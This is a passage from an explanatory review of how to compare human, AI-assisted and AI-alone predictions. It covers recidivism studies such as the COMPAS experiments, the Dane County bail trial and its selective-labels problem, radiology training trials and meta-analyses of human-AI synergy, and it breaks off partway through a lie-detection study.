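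Researchers should also fix the threshold before they look at the results. The AI must not have been trained on the test cases, or it may partly be repeating answers from its training data. In *The limits of human predictions of recidivism*, Lin, Jung and colleagues (2020) fitted a statistical model to 6,214 defendants and tested it on 1,000 others. For smaller datasets, they fitted the model to every case but one, predicted the one left out, and repeated this for each case.

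### How information and feedback changed the human score

Lin and colleagues were responding to a well-known experiment on COMPAS, the commercial risk score used in Broward County. In *The Accuracy, Fairness, and Limits of Predicting Recidivism*, Dressel and Farid (2018) concluded that COMPAS was no more accurate than people with little or no expertise in criminal justice. They showed 400 online workers 50 short descriptions of defendants each and asked whether each defendant would reoffend within two years. The workers were right 62% of the time on average, and COMPAS was right 65% of the time. Taking the majority answer of 20 workers for each defendant raised accuracy to 67%.

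The company behind COMPAS, equivant, objected to Dressel and Farid's description of the software as using 137 features. According to its *Official Response to Science Advances*, most of these are not predictors of risk. The company also objected that the study had no independent validation sample.

The pooled workers and COMPAS had similar accuracy but made different errors. Tan, Adebayo and colleagues (2018) reanalysed the data in *Investigating Human + Machine Complementarity for Recidivism Predictions* and found that the workers had a false negative rate of 32% and a false positive rate of 36%, while COMPAS had 38% and 31%. The workers missed fewer reoffenders but wrongly flagged more people who did not reoffend, so which was better depends on the relative harm of the two errors.

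Lin and colleagues suspected that the experiment had made the task unusually easy for people. The descriptions listed only a few facts, nearly all of them useful. Workers learned after every prediction whether they had been right. And since 48% of the defendants had been rearrested, workers who said yes about half the time weren't far off. The new experiments varied all three conditions, using 645 workers and four sets of cases. These are the accuracies for the two sets from Broward County, with the feedback figures taken from each worker's last 10 predictions:

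| What people predicted | Base rate | People without feedback | People with feedback | COMPAS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any new arrest | 48% | 62% | 64% | 65% |
| Arrest for a violent crime | 11% | 60% | 83% | 89% |

In the first row, which repeats the original conditions, feedback made a difference of only two points, and Dressel and Farid's result held up. The large gap appeared when the outcome was rare. Lin and colleagues had told all the workers the base rate, but those without feedback still predicted violence far too often. Feedback seems to have helped mainly by making people predict it less often. COMPAS's 89% accuracy only matches what you would get by predicting that nobody will be arrested for a violent crime.

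A test of ranking is more informative. In one set of cases, 9% of people on probation had gone back to prison, and the descriptions included 10 extra facts on topics such as work and drug use. Lin and colleagues measured what share of the reoffenders each predictor placed in the riskiest half of cases. Workers without feedback placed 58% there, barely better than the 50% expected by chance. The LSI-R, another widely used risk tool, placed 74% there, and the researchers' own model placed 80%. When the descriptions contained only a few facts, people did about as well as the model. The extra facts improved the model's ranking but hardly helped people, so an experiment that gives both only a few facts can make people look more competitive than they would be with a full file.

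In Scientific American's *Will Past Criminals Reoffend?*, Dressel and Farid disagreed that the feedback was unrealistic. Farid argued that judges and probation officers build up knowledge over years that online workers don't have. Lin and colleagues note that judges may never find out what happened to the people they sentenced. Both points seem right, since years in court could teach someone which facts matter without teaching them how often defendants reoffend.

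Some evidence suggests that people's backgrounds affect how accurately they predict. In *A Comparative User Study of Human Predictions in Algorithm-Supported Recidivism Risk Assessment*, Portela, Castillo and colleagues (2022) gave the same task to online workers and to 54 students and professionals in data science, criminology and social work, and the second group predicted more accurately. Experiments with online workers therefore probably underestimate experts somewhat, though neither the 2018 nor the 2020 study tested judges.

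### The question, the pay and the effort

Lin and colleagues asked for probabilities and counted anything above 50% as a yes. Fogliato and colleagues asked for both a probability and a yes or no, and found that workers often predicted a rearrest after putting its probability well below 50%. On average, the workers gave a probability of about 50% but predicted rearrest for 59% of offenders. The risk tool predicted rearrest for 29.5%, and 42% were rearrested. If Lin and colleagues' workers did the same, asking them for a yes or no might have produced even more false alarms about violent crime.

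How much influence the AI appears to have also depends on whether people are asked for a probability or a yes-or-no answer. In Fogliato and colleagues' study, workers moved their probabilities substantially towards the tool's estimate but rarely changed a yes to a no or the reverse.

Most experiments pay participants small sums for accuracy. Fogliato and colleagues offered a bonus of up to $5. Their participants spent a median of 10 seconds per case, and about 900 of the 1,438 people who tried the survey failed a check on whether they were reading the descriptions. Careless participants lower the unaided score but may also follow advice less sensibly, so they could make assistance look better or worse.

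Feedback doesn't necessarily make people take more advice. In a bail experiment reported in *machine assisted decision making*, telling people the true outcome after each case didn't make them more likely to follow the machine's advice, even though the machine was slightly more accurate on average than real judges.

### When people have already used the AI many times

Most trials treat a person's first assisted prediction and their hundredth as the same thing. Only 51 of the 274 that Wang and Baiocchi reviewed examined whether the effect changed with exposure or lingered after the AI was taken away. They recommend that researchers distinguish four effects. Suppose that, after some months, doctors with different histories would be right this often:

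| AI on earlier cases | AI on this case | Right answers |
|---|---|---|
| Never | No | 70% |
| Never | Yes | 78% |
| Always | Yes | 74% |
| Always | No | 66% |

The immediate effect is the gain from using the AI for the first time, here 78 − 70 = 8 points. The habituation effect is how much earlier use changes assisted performance, 74 − 78 = −4. The global effect is the sum of these two, 74 − 70 = 4, which a hospital would want to know before introducing the AI everywhere. The skilling effect is how much earlier use changes unaided performance, 66 − 70 = −4, where a negative value means people have lost skill.

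A short experiment with newcomers mostly measures the immediate effect. A longer trial with separate groups measures the global effect at the time of measurement. If a hospital that had used the AI for years switched it off for a random selection of cases, it would compare 74% with the AI to 66% without it and find a benefit of 8 points, twice the true gain from introducing the AI. This comparison measures the global effect minus the skilling effect, so any skill that doctors have lost increases the measured benefit.

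Mixing assisted and unaided cases causes a different error. If people see the AI on only half their cases, their habits don't develop as they would with constant use. Wang and Baiocchi work out the consequences for a simple model in which people agree with the AI more often the more they have used it, whether it is right or wrong. In a long trial, the estimated global effect is off by:

−(1 − p) × (2a − 1) × b

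Here p is the share of cases with AI, a is the AI's accuracy, and b is the rise in agreement that comes from constant use. With p at 50%, a at 80% and b at 20 points, the trial understates the benefit by 6 points, because this AI is usually right and deferring to it more often improves predictions. If people instead come to ignore the AI after seeing its mistakes, the trial overstates the benefit.

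Wang and Baiocchi propose a design, the stepped double wedge, that can measure all four effects. Some people always have the AI, some never do, and others gain or lose it at staggered times. At any moment, researchers can compare people who are doing the same job but have different histories of AI use.

The design needs many participants. In simulations of growing deference to the AI, when earlier use had a strong influence, the design needed more than about 175 people to estimate the global effect with a smaller overall error than randomising individual cases. When the influence was weak, it needed nearly 3,700. The median trial in the review had 89. Most researchers would find it more practical to keep people in one arm throughout and report how much participants had used the AI beforehand.

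### AI as a trainer and as a tool

The Chinese hospital experiment separated what trainees learned from AI from what they gained by having it in front of them. He and colleagues published the accuracy of each group and enough about sensitivity to work out the error rates:

| AI in the workshop | AI while judging scans | Accuracy | FNR | FPR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | 67.8% | 21% | 43% |
| Yes | No | 71.0% | 25% | 33% |
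| No | Yes | 75.5% | 29% | 20% |
| Yes | Yes | 81.3% | 17% | 21% |

Including AI in the workshop raised trainees' later unaided accuracy by 3.2 points. AI assistance while judging scans raised accuracy by 7.7 points for trainees whose workshop had no AI, and by 10.3 points for those whose workshop did. The measured benefit of assistance therefore depended on how trainees had been taught. Even the best group was slightly less accurate than the AI alone, at 83.3%, so there was augmentation but no sign of synergy.

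Trainees who had AI only while judging scans raised less than half as many false alarms as the unaided group, but they missed more cancers. Half the scans were malignant, and on this set the assistance did more harm than good if a miss is more than about three times as bad as a false alarm. Trainees who had AI in both phases made fewer errors of both kinds than the unaided group, although the difference in missed cancers wasn't statistically significant.

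He and colleagues argue that trainees also learned from the workshop AI when to trust the system. Trainees who'd had it rejected the AI's correct answers 15.5% of the time, against 22.8% for the other trainees. The evidence that they were better at spotting its mistakes is weaker. On the five scans that the AI got wrong at the 50% threshold, both groups rejected its answer about two thirds of the time. A difference appeared only when the researchers raised the threshold to 95%, which, judging by their test statistics, made the AI wrong on 13 scans. At that threshold, a trainee who saw an 80% probability of cancer and answered "malignant" counts as having overruled the AI, even though her answer agreed with its estimate that cancer was likely.

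The researchers also simulated committees of three trainees deciding by majority. When trainees had AI in both phases, committees reached 88.8%, up from 81.3% for individuals. When they had AI only in the workshop, the gain was much smaller, from 71.0% for individuals to 73.3% for committees, because members tended to make the same mistakes.

In the second experiment, with 240 other trainees, one group used AI for the first 15 scans and assessed the remaining 15 without it. They scored 87.7% on the unaided scans, 9.9 points higher than trainees who had never had AI, so using AI for only 15 scans greatly improved their unaided performance. A third group had a workshop that showed only the outline of each nodule and its probability of cancer, and scored 82.4% unaided.

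Learning of this size would noticeably bias a crossover study. These trainees had received less than an hour and a half of instruction, so experienced radiologists would probably learn less. The AI also left the whole scan visible, so the trainees still had to look at it and decide for themselves. They took the unaided test immediately after the assisted scans, and someone who relies on AI for years could still lose skill.

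## How can the three be compared when the decision hides the outcome?

When a judge requires cash bail, nobody learns what the defendant would have done if released without it. Suppose he pays and doesn't reoffend before his trial. The bail may have kept him out of trouble, or he may never have been a risk. Researchers call this the selective labels problem, because they see outcomes ("labels" in machine learning) only for cases decided one way. Lenders have the same problem with the loans they refuse.

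In a bail study, a positive case is a defendant who would reoffend or miss court if released without cash bail, and requiring cash bail counts as a positive prediction. A defendant released without it who does either is a false negative, and one who does neither is a true negative. The defendants required to post cash bail are a mix of true and false positives, and researchers can't tell which are which, so they can't calculate the judge's accuracy, FPR or FNR.

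Leaving those defendants out would make the comparison unfair, because the judge can't have false positives among the people he released, while a risk tool that would have recommended bail for some of them can have many. Another option is to assume that defendants who got bail would have behaved like released defendants with similar records. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) derives exact results under an assumption of this kind, but only a range of possible results if the judge has information that the algorithm lacks. In the Dane County bail trial, the judge also heard the lawyers' arguments, so the assumption would be hard to defend.

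### Randomising what the judge sees

Ben-Michael and colleagues avoid that assumption by randomising whether the judge sees the tool's recommendation. The two groups of defendants are then alike on average, including in how many would reoffend if released. Here is an invented result with 1,000 hearings in each arm:

| | Released, did not reoffend | Released, reoffended | Cash bail |
|---|---|---|---|
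| Judge without the tool | 570 | 180 | 250 |
| Judge with the tool | 560 | 160 | 280 |

With the tool, the judge released 20 fewer people who reoffended and 10 fewer who didn't. Since both arms contain the same number of people who would stay out of trouble, the 10 who are missing from the first column must be among those who got cash bail. The tool therefore caused 10 more false positives. In symbols, the total number of negative cases is the same in both arms:

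TN(without) + FP(without) = TN(with) + FP(with)

Rearranging gives:

FP(with) − FP(without) = −[TN(with) − TN(without)]

Everything on the right can be counted, even though neither number on the left can. If 700 people in each arm would have stayed out of trouble, false positives rose from 130 to 140. If 800 would have, they rose from 230 to 240. Either way, the judge made 10 more false positives and 20 fewer misses with the tool, so the total number of errors fell by 10. (One line of the paper as published in the journal PNAS in 2025 lacks the minus sign, but the theorem that follows has it, and so does the 2024 preprint.)

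The method requires that the recommendation affect defendants only through the judge's decision. This would not hold if, for example, defendants who learned that a formula had rated them high-risk behaved differently after release. Ben-Michael and colleagues assume that defendants didn't know whether the judge had seen a recommendation. But *Randomized Control Trial Evaluation of the Implementation of the PSA-DMF* (Danser, Greiner and colleagues, 2024), a summary of the trial's final report, states that the prosecution and defence lawyers also had access to the recommendation. A defence lawyer could have told the client, though this seems unlikely to have changed many people's behaviour.

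### Why the AI-alone result is a range

No defendant in the trial had bail set by the tool alone, but the researchers knew what it would have recommended for each one. Ben-Michael and colleagues give these counts for the 943 cases in which the judge decided without seeing the recommendation:

| | Tool recommends release | Tool recommends cash bail |
|---|---|---|
| Judge released | 510 | 195 |
| Judge required cash bail | 89 | 149 |

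In the 510 and 149 cases where the judge and the tool agree, they are either both right or both wrong, so these cases don't affect the difference between them. In the 195 cases where only the tool would have required bail, the judge released the defendant, so the outcome is known. In the other 89 cases, 9.4% of the total, only the judge required bail, so we don't know whether the defendants would have reoffended if released. If all 89 would have, the judge caught 89 people whom the tool would have missed, and if none would have, the judge made 89 false positives that the tool would have avoided.

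From these cases alone, the difference in false positives could lie anywhere in a range 9.4 percentage points wide. In the other arm, where the judge saw the recommendation, he required bail against the tool's advice in only 7.4% of cases, so more outcomes were visible. Because cases were randomised, those outcomes are informative about both arms. Ben-Michael and colleagues combined the arms and used defendants' characteristics to reduce the range to 6 points.

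The range can be much wider if the judge often detains people the tool would release. In *Supporting Information for Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues applied the method to the Pennsylvania offenders from Fogliato and colleagues' experiment. In 27% of those cases, the judge had incarcerated someone the tool predicted would not be rearrested. The resulting ranges all included zero, so the data couldn't show whether the tool or the judges were more accurate.

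### What happened in Dane County

The tool in the trial was the Public Safety Assessment (PSA), which uses a defendant's age and criminal history to score the risks of missing court, committing a new offence and committing a new violent offence. Separate local rules turn the scores into a recommendation of cash bail or release on a "signature bond", which requires no deposit. Ben-Michael and colleagues analysed 1,891 first arrests. Across both arms, 18% of defendants missed court, 25% committed a new offence and 5% committed a new violent one.

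Seeing the recommendation didn't significantly change the judge's misclassification rate (the share of all decisions that were wrong) for any of the three outcomes. Shin's *Replication Codes for Does AI help humans make better decisions?* gives the estimates for new criminal activity. With the tool, the judge made 1.8 more misses and 2.4 more false positives per 100 hearings, a total of about 4.2 more errors. The standard error was 3.6, so the 95% confidence interval runs from about 3 fewer errors to 11 more.

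Ben-Michael and colleagues describe the misclassification rate as unchanged and the estimates as relatively precise. Both descriptions seem too strong, because the interval includes a harm of 11 points. By their own calculation, a trial of 2,000 cases would detect a true change of 5 points only 30% of the time, and a change of 10 points 82% of the time. The trial is fairly good evidence against a large improvement, but it could easily have missed a moderate harm.

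The judge required cash bail in 25.2% of cases without the recommendation and 25.6% with it. He agreed with the tool in 75.5% of cases when he saw its recommendation and 69.9% when he didn't. The recommendation therefore changed which defendants had to post cash bail more than how many did. Because the cash bail rate was almost the same in both arms, comparing them gives some information about how well the judge chose, and a general shift towards leniency or severity can't explain the result.

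Ben-Michael and colleagues found a clearer difference between the tool alone and the unaided judge. For new criminal activity, the tool would have made between 6.7 and 12.7 more false positives per 100 cases than the judge. It would have made anywhere from 4 fewer to 2 more misses, a difference that wasn't statistically significant. In total, the tool would have made between 2.7 and 14.7 more errors, but equal accuracy is still possible once sampling error is included.

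Which is better also depends on the cost ratio. Ben-Michael and colleagues express it the other way round, as the number of misses that one false positive is worth, and searched for values at which the evidence significantly favoured the judge or the tool. The PNAS version gives the figure for new criminal activity, and the preprint, which uses the same 1,891 cases, gives the other two:

| Outcome | The judge is preferred if a false positive is worth at least | Equivalent cost ratio |
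|---|---|---|
| Missing court | 1.63 misses | 0.61 or less |
| New criminal activity | 1.78 misses | 0.56 or less |
| New violent criminal activity | 0.35 misses | 2.9 or less |

The tool was never significantly better, even when a false positive counted only a hundredth as much as a miss. At higher cost ratios than those in the table, the result was unclear. If someone thinks failing to prevent a new offence is as bad as requiring bail unnecessarily (a cost ratio of 1), the trial doesn't establish that the judge was better. It also isn't an extreme view that a violent crime is five times as bad as unnecessary bail, and the trial doesn't establish that the judge was better at that ratio either.

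The data are also interim, covering around 40% of the trial's cases. Shin says they illustrate the method and warns against drawing substantive conclusions from them, but the paper's abstract presents the findings without that warning. In the final report, Danser and colleagues used the full data and a simpler comparison of outcomes. They found new criminal activity in 28% of cases with the tool and 27% without it, and no significant differences in missed court dates, violent offences, days in jail before trial or measures of racial fairness.

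### How the judge's other cases could affect the result

All of these estimates assume that a recommendation in one case doesn't influence the judge's decision in another. Raji and Liu (2025) doubt this in *Evaluating Prediction-based Interventions with Human Decision Makers In Mind*. The interim data came from one judge, who saw the recommendation only in even-numbered cases. A judge who wants to treat defendants consistently might ignore a score that is available only half the time, and the measured effect would then be smaller than if he had the tool in every case.

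Ben-Michael and colleagues tried to limit the problem by using only each defendant's first arrest. This prevents an earlier recommendation about the same person from influencing the judge, but what he learned about the tool from other people's cases could still influence him.

Raji and Liu also suggest that the tool's threshold can affect how much attention people pay to it. Someone who can act on only a limited number of warnings may start to disregard a tool that calls too many people high-risk. If so, changing the threshold would change the results for assisted people as well as for the AI alone. They support this with models and simulations, which don't show whether real judges behave this way.

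### Was the tool worse, or only stricter?

Across both arms, the tool recommended cash bail in 679 of the 1,891 cases (36%), and the judge required it in 481 (25%). A tool that recommends bail that much more often than the judge will nearly always produce more false positives, even if it is good at predicting who will reoffend.

In the arm without recommendations, the tool would have required bail for about 11 more defendants per 100 than the judge did. Because about a quarter of defendants committed a new offence, choosing those 11 extra people at random would have added roughly 8 false positives. The estimated increase for the tool was between 6.7 and 12.7, so the trial's clearest finding about the tool alone is close to what we would expect if the judge had kept his own decisions and also required bail for randomly chosen defendants.

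Ben-Michael and colleagues found that a policy of never requiring cash bail beat the judge if a miss counted less than about half as much as a false positive. The evidence favours the judge over the tool only if a miss counts less than 0.56 times as much as a false positive. So in almost all of the range where the judge is significantly better than the tool, the judge is also worse than a policy that makes no predictions. Where false positives count this heavily, the ranking depends on strictness: never requiring bail (0%) comes first, then the judge, who requires it in 25% of cases, then the tool, at 36%.

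The Dane County result therefore applies to the PSA combined with the county's rules for turning scores into recommendations. It doesn't show whether the judge's choices or the tool's would be better if both required bail for 25% of defendants. For a rate-matched comparison, researchers would raise the tool's threshold until it also required bail for 25%. The method allows this because it works for any rule that researchers can apply to every defendant, but Ben-Michael and colleagues used it to test other rules.

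One of those was to ask Llama 3, a language model long surpassed by newer ones, to make the decision from the facts used to calculate the PSA. It produced substantially more false positives than the judge. The prompt told it to choose cash bail if the risks were "too high" without defining the phrase, so the threshold depended on how the model interpreted it. This result has the same weakness as the one for the PSA.

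Danser and colleagues think the PSA probably didn't separate risks well in Dane County. They found that among people who spent at least a day out of jail before their case ended, those with high risk scores missed court only modestly more often than those with low scores. But selective labels may affect this finding too. If the judge released high-scoring defendants mainly when something else about them was reassuring, the scores would seem less predictive than they are.

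Ben-Michael and colleagues also looked for groups of defendants for whom the judge should follow the tool. The best rule they found was to follow the tool only when its scores for missing court and new offences were relatively high and it also warned of violence. Even under the least favourable assumption about the hidden outcomes, this rule reduced misclassification, but only by 0.4 of a percentage point. The tool's most serious warnings may therefore be useful, but they estimated this gain from the same data they used to find the rule.

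A second trial of the PSA, in four Utah counties, shows how much the comparison depends on the local judges. In *Triage Score*, Imai, Shin and colleagues (2026) analysed 9,855 first arrests. Their counts imply that the tool recommended against release without bail in about 35% of cases, almost the same share as in Dane County. But judges required cash bail in about 82% of cases when they didn't see the recommendation and 76% when they did. Because these judges were much stricter than the tool, counting false positives would probably favour the tool, even though the PSA calculates its scores the same way everywhere.

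### When a correct prediction doesn't help

Ben-Michael and colleagues count cash bail as correct if the defendant would have reoffended without it. They acknowledge that this ignores what he would do with it. Imai and colleagues divide defendants into four groups according to what would happen under each decision:

| Group | Released without bail | Given cash bail |
|---|---|---|
| Safe | Does not reoffend | Does not reoffend |
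| Preventable | Reoffends | Does not reoffend |
| Hopeless | Reoffends | Reoffends |
| Backlash | Does not reoffend | Reoffends |

Bail for someone in the "hopeless" group counts as a true positive, although it prevents nothing. Danser and colleagues estimate that bail would deter only about 5% of defendants in Dane County. If that is right, most of the judge's true positives and most of the tool's did nothing to reduce crime or missed court dates. Better predictions could have made bail decisions considerably more accurate with little effect on public safety. This may help explain why outcomes in the full trial were so similar with and without the tool.

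Imai and colleagues propose scoring each decision by what would happen under both options. A county could then give no credit for bail that prevents nothing. This method assumes that researchers can account for everything that influenced both the judge's decision and the defendant's behaviour, which is a stronger assumption than randomising the recommendation requires. The assumption is more plausible in Utah than in Dane County, because the Utah judges decided from paper files without a hearing, and the researchers obtained the same files, including the police officers' written accounts of the arrests.

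The bounds from Dane County would be of little use in Utah. The Utah judges saw the tool's recommendation but went against it and required bail in 46% of all cases, so the range for the tool's false positives could be more than 40 percentage points wide.

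## Do people predict better with an AI assistant, and better than the AI alone?

On average, people in experiments do better with AI than without it, but not as well as whichever of the two, the person or the AI, does better alone. The same research group has found this in two syntheses of almost entirely different experiments. *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments from 74 papers that appeared between January 2020 and June 2023, before most research used generative AI. The group then built AutoAnalysis, a synthesis of experiments with generative AI. AI agents keep it updated by searching for new papers, deciding which qualify and extracting the results. The version of October 26, 2026 covers 420 papers.

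Both syntheses report results as Hedges' g, the difference between two average scores divided by the standard deviation of participants' scores, with a correction for small samples. If unaided people average 70% with a standard deviation of 10 points, a g of 0.5 means assisted people average 75%.

| | 2024 synthesis | AutoAnalysis, October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Assisted people compared with unaided people | 0.64 (0.53 to 0.74) | 0.53 (0.45 to 0.61) |
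| Number of effect sizes | 370 | 1,955 |
| Assisted people compared with the better of unaided people and AI alone | −0.23 (−0.39 to −0.07) | −0.35 (−0.52 to −0.18) |
| Number of effect sizes | 370 | 171 |

The ranges are 95% confidence intervals. If scores follow a bell curve, the average assisted person does better than about 74% of unaided people when g is 0.64, and better than about 70% when g is 0.53. With a standard deviation of 10 points, the shortfalls in the third row would be 2.3 and 3.5 points.

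A negative figure in that row means that assisted people did worse than the better of unaided people and the AI alone, but not necessarily worse than both. AutoAnalysis uses "negative synergy" in this sense, but in the supplement to the preprint of *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (2024), the term means doing worse than both. Assisted people usually beat unaided people, so a negative figure usually means that they did worse than the AI.

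The 2024 synthesis is more relevant to yes-or-no predictions than AutoAnalysis, which also covers decisions but includes a lot of research on writing, programming and other creative work. About 85% of the synthesis's effect sizes came from tasks in which people chose among fixed options, and in more than 95% of the systems a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's output. On these decision tasks, assisted people did worse than the better of unaided people and the AI alone (g = −0.27).

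### Who is better alone?

The 2024 results depended heavily on whether people or the AI performed better alone. In experiments where unaided people were better than the AI, assisted people beat both, with a g of 0.46. Where the AI was better, assisted people did worse than the AI alone by a g of 0.54, but still beat unaided people by a g of 0.74.

AI advice helped people in both kinds of experiment. Where people were better than the AI, the better arm was unaided people, so synergy and augmentation are the same thing. Where the AI was better, the advice closed very roughly 58% of the gap between people and the AI (0.74 out of 0.74 + 0.54), but assisted people still did worse than the AI alone.

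*When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?* (Campagner, Cabitza and Crupi, 2026) found a similar pattern in seven clinical studies. In each one, clinicians gave an answer, saw the AI's answer and then made a final decision.

| Task | Unaided accuracy | AI alone | Assisted accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gastrointestinal bleeding, on video | 73% | 83% | 78% |
| Heart rhythms, on ECG traces | 59% | 70% | 66% |
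| Knee lesions, on MRI scans | 76% | 80% | 77% |
| Inflammation of the small bowel, on video | 78% | 81% | 80% |
| Spinal fractures, on X-rays | 79% | 78% | 88% |
| Ulcerative colitis, on video | 83% | 80% | 84% |
| Colorectal lesions, on video | 77% | 73% | 80% |

Assistance raised accuracy in all seven studies. It produced synergy only in the last three, where the clinicians were already at least as accurate as the AI. Five of the seven studies used a simulated AI, and the other two used real systems for spinal fractures and colorectal lesions.

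To beat an AI, people who overrule it generally have to be right more often than wrong. In the bleeding study, clinicians kept their own answer against the AI's 1,059 times and were right in 39% of those cases. In the colorectal study they did so 1,205 times and were right in 79%. (Why people overrule good advice is the subject of the next section.)

Some of the apparent synergy may not come from the AI's advice. In the colitis study, clinicians got 70 more of 4,336 decisions right after seeing the AI's answer than before. In 52 cases, their final answer was right even though their first answer and the AI's were both wrong. In 15 cases, they abandoned a right answer that the AI had also given. The net gain of 37 from these cases is more than half of the total gain. It can't have come from choosing the better of two answers, but a second look at the video might explain it.

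Human and AI judgments can also be combined without giving the person the final decision. Max Planck Society's *Human–AI collectives make the most accurate medical diagnoses* describes a study that combined separate diagnoses from people and AI models, using more than 40,000 diagnoses of over 2,100 written cases. The mixed groups were more accurate than either medical professionals or AI systems alone, because people and AI made different mistakes that partly cancelled out. This suggests that people and AI often have something to add to each other, even if showing a person the AI's answer is a poor way to combine them.

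### Type of task, division of labour and explanations

In the 2024 synthesis, tasks that involved creating something, such as text or images, had a g of 0.19 against the better arm. There were only 34 of these effect sizes and the confidence interval included zero, but the difference from decision tasks was statistically significant. AutoAnalysis gives a possible reason for the difference, which is that the AI clearly outperformed unaided people on decision tasks but the two performed more alike on creation tasks, so assisted people had less of a gap to close.

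The syntheses differ on whether it helps to give the person and the AI separate parts of a task. Vaccaro and colleagues found no significant effect in 2024, when only three experiments had assigned the parts in advance. In AutoAnalysis, dividing the work was associated with more augmentation (p = 0.005) and more synergy (p = 0.031). A system that clears some mammograms and leaves the rest to radiologists divides the work, but neither synthesis tested that arrangement specifically.

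They also differ on explanations, the reasons an AI gives for its answer. Explanations made no significant difference in the 2024 study, but were associated with more augmentation in AutoAnalysis (p = 0.002).

Vaccaro and colleagues describe all of AutoAnalysis's findings about such features as exploratory, including the one about whether the person or the AI is stronger alone. They tested each feature separately and didn't adjust for the number of tests, so a p-value of 0.031 is weak evidence. Experiments with explanations may also have used better AI systems or more motivated participants. The 2024 comparisons have the same problem, because researchers didn't randomly assign experiments a strong or weak AI. The finding about relative strength is still the most convincing, since the 2024 difference was large and much of it follows from simple arithmetic.

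Explanations might work only if people can find out whether the AI was right. Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026), in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, went back to the 74 papers in the 2024 synthesis and found that just 10 included conditions in which participants learned the correct answer after each case. The typical study had one session, no practice and about 30 cases. These are the results against the better arm for the conditions with explanations:

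| | g | 95% credible interval | Effect sizes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explanations with feedback | 0.30 | −0.18 to 0.48 | 24 |
| Explanations without feedback | −0.31 | −0.48 to −0.11 | 148 |

Without explanations, feedback made no clear difference. Berger and colleagues argue that feedback lets people learn when an explanation signals a reliable answer. This is plausible, but no experiment in the set randomly varied feedback, and the positive estimate comes from only 24 effect sizes and has an interval that includes zero. The pattern still suggests that the negative averages partly reflect how researchers have run their experiments. But experiments without feedback aren't necessarily unrealistic, since judges may not get feedback either.

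### How much do the averages tell us?

The results behind these averages aren't similar, so a hospital considering a particular AI system can't assume that its own result would be near the average. The I² statistic estimates how much of the variation between results comes from something other than sampling error. In the 2024 analysis it was 93.8% for augmentation and 97.7% for synergy, and in AutoAnalysis it was 92.9% and 93.8%, respectively. Almost all of the variation therefore reflects real differences in tasks, people, AI systems and methods.

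The results can also depend on when the studies were done. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) note in *Confirmation bias* that the 2024 synthesis, when restricted to studies from 2022 and 2023, found no overall gain or loss for assisted people compared with the better of unaided people and AI alone. The newer experiments in AutoAnalysis show a loss again.

Hedges' g puts very different measures on one scale. AutoAnalysis reverses the sign for measures where lower is better, such as error rates and completion times, so that a positive g always means an improvement. If AI makes people faster but less accurate, the experiment contributes one positive and one negative effect, which can cancel out. Two kinds of error can also cancel out. The trainees in the Chinese hospital who had AI only while judging scans would contribute a positive effect for specificity and a negative one for sensitivity.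 Averaging the two implicitly sets how much each kind of error counts, based on how much participants' scores varied and how precisely the study measured them rather than on how bad a missed cancer is.

An AI working alone will nearly always be faster than a person who has to read its answer and decide whether to accept it. An experiment that measures performance by speed will therefore almost certainly find no synergy, however good the assisted people's decisions are.

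Even for accuracy alone, g depends on how much participants' scores vary. A gain of 5 points is a g of 0.5 if the standard deviation of scores is 10 points, and a g of 1 if the standard deviation is 5 points. The same number of extra correct answers can therefore make assistance look twice as effective in a group of similarly skilled specialists as in a mixed group.

The average for augmentation may be too high. In both syntheses, smaller experiments tended to report larger gains over unaided people, which can happen when researchers don't publish small experiments with disappointing results. A standard method for estimating the number of missing results gave zero for AutoAnalysis, but Vaccaro and colleagues say this isn't conclusive. AutoAnalysis also excludes preprints, and its agents could have missed papers or misread them. The researchers themselves checked only 30 papers at each stage.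 A second AI model, from another company, checked another 30 at each stage and found no errors in the means, standard deviations and sample sizes. These checks don't show how many eligible papers the search missed.

The synergy figure in AutoAnalysis comes from only 54 experiments, compared with 451 for the augmentation figure. Researchers who measured the AI alone may have chosen tasks where they expected it to be strong. Because the two averages cover different sets of experiments, subtracting one from the other would not give the AI's lead over unaided people. Excluding eight outlying experiments reduces the loss from −0.35 to −0.20, which is still statistically significant.

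### A benchmark that benefits from luck

Both syntheses compare assisted people with either unaided people or the AI, whichever did better in the same experiment. This makes the test slightly unfair to assisted people, because when the other two scores are close, the higher one is often inflated by luck.

Suppose that unaided people, assisted people and the AI would all be right 75% of the time in the long run. In any one experiment, chance moves each arm's score up or down by 3 points, with equal probability. There are four equally likely results for the two arms that serve as the benchmark:

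| Unaided people | AI alone | Better of the two |
|---|---|---|
| 72% | 72% | 72% |
| 72% | 78% | 78% |
| 78% | 72% | 78% |
| 78% | 78% | 78% |

Suppose unaided people, the AI alone and assisted people are equally good, each with a true average of 75%. The higher of the unaided and AI-alone scores would average 76.5%, because picking the higher score favors lucky results. Assisted people have only one score, so theirs would average 75%. They would appear to do worse by 1.5 points on average, which is a g of −0.15 if the standard deviation between participants is 10 points.

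Chance can easily move a score by 3 points in a test as small as the one in the Chinese hospital, but larger experiments have less noise. If each average had the noise expected with 50 participants, and the noise was independent, the apparent loss would be a g of about −0.08. The problem also disappears when one arm is far ahead. If the AI's true accuracy in the example were 85%, it would score higher every time, so the benchmark would average 85%, which is correct.

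Luck in choosing the benchmark could therefore explain some of the average loss, but probably not most of it. In 2024, the losses came from experiments where the AI did better than people, and at −0.54 they were too large to be explained by luck. Researchers can avoid the problem by comparing assisted people separately with unaided people and with the AI alone, or by using one set of cases to decide which of those two is better and another to make the comparison.

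### Detecting lies with an AI that is usually right

Loconte, Monaro and colleagues (2025) give an example of a large loss in *Humans incorrectly reject confident accusatory AI judgments*. They asked 373 online participants to each judge ten written statements about experiences such as surgery or a car accident. Half the statements were lies. Participants saw an AI's judgment on a scale from −50 (certainly a lie) to 50 (certainly true) and gave their own on the same scale.

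The AI was fictitious. The researchers created its judgments by reversing some of the correct answers, so that it was right 89% of the time for one group of participants and 54% for the other. Both groups knew how accurate their AI was.

| | Assisted people | AI alone |
|---|---|---|
| More accurate AI | 0.76 | 0.90 |
| Less accurate AI | 0.57 | 0.54 |

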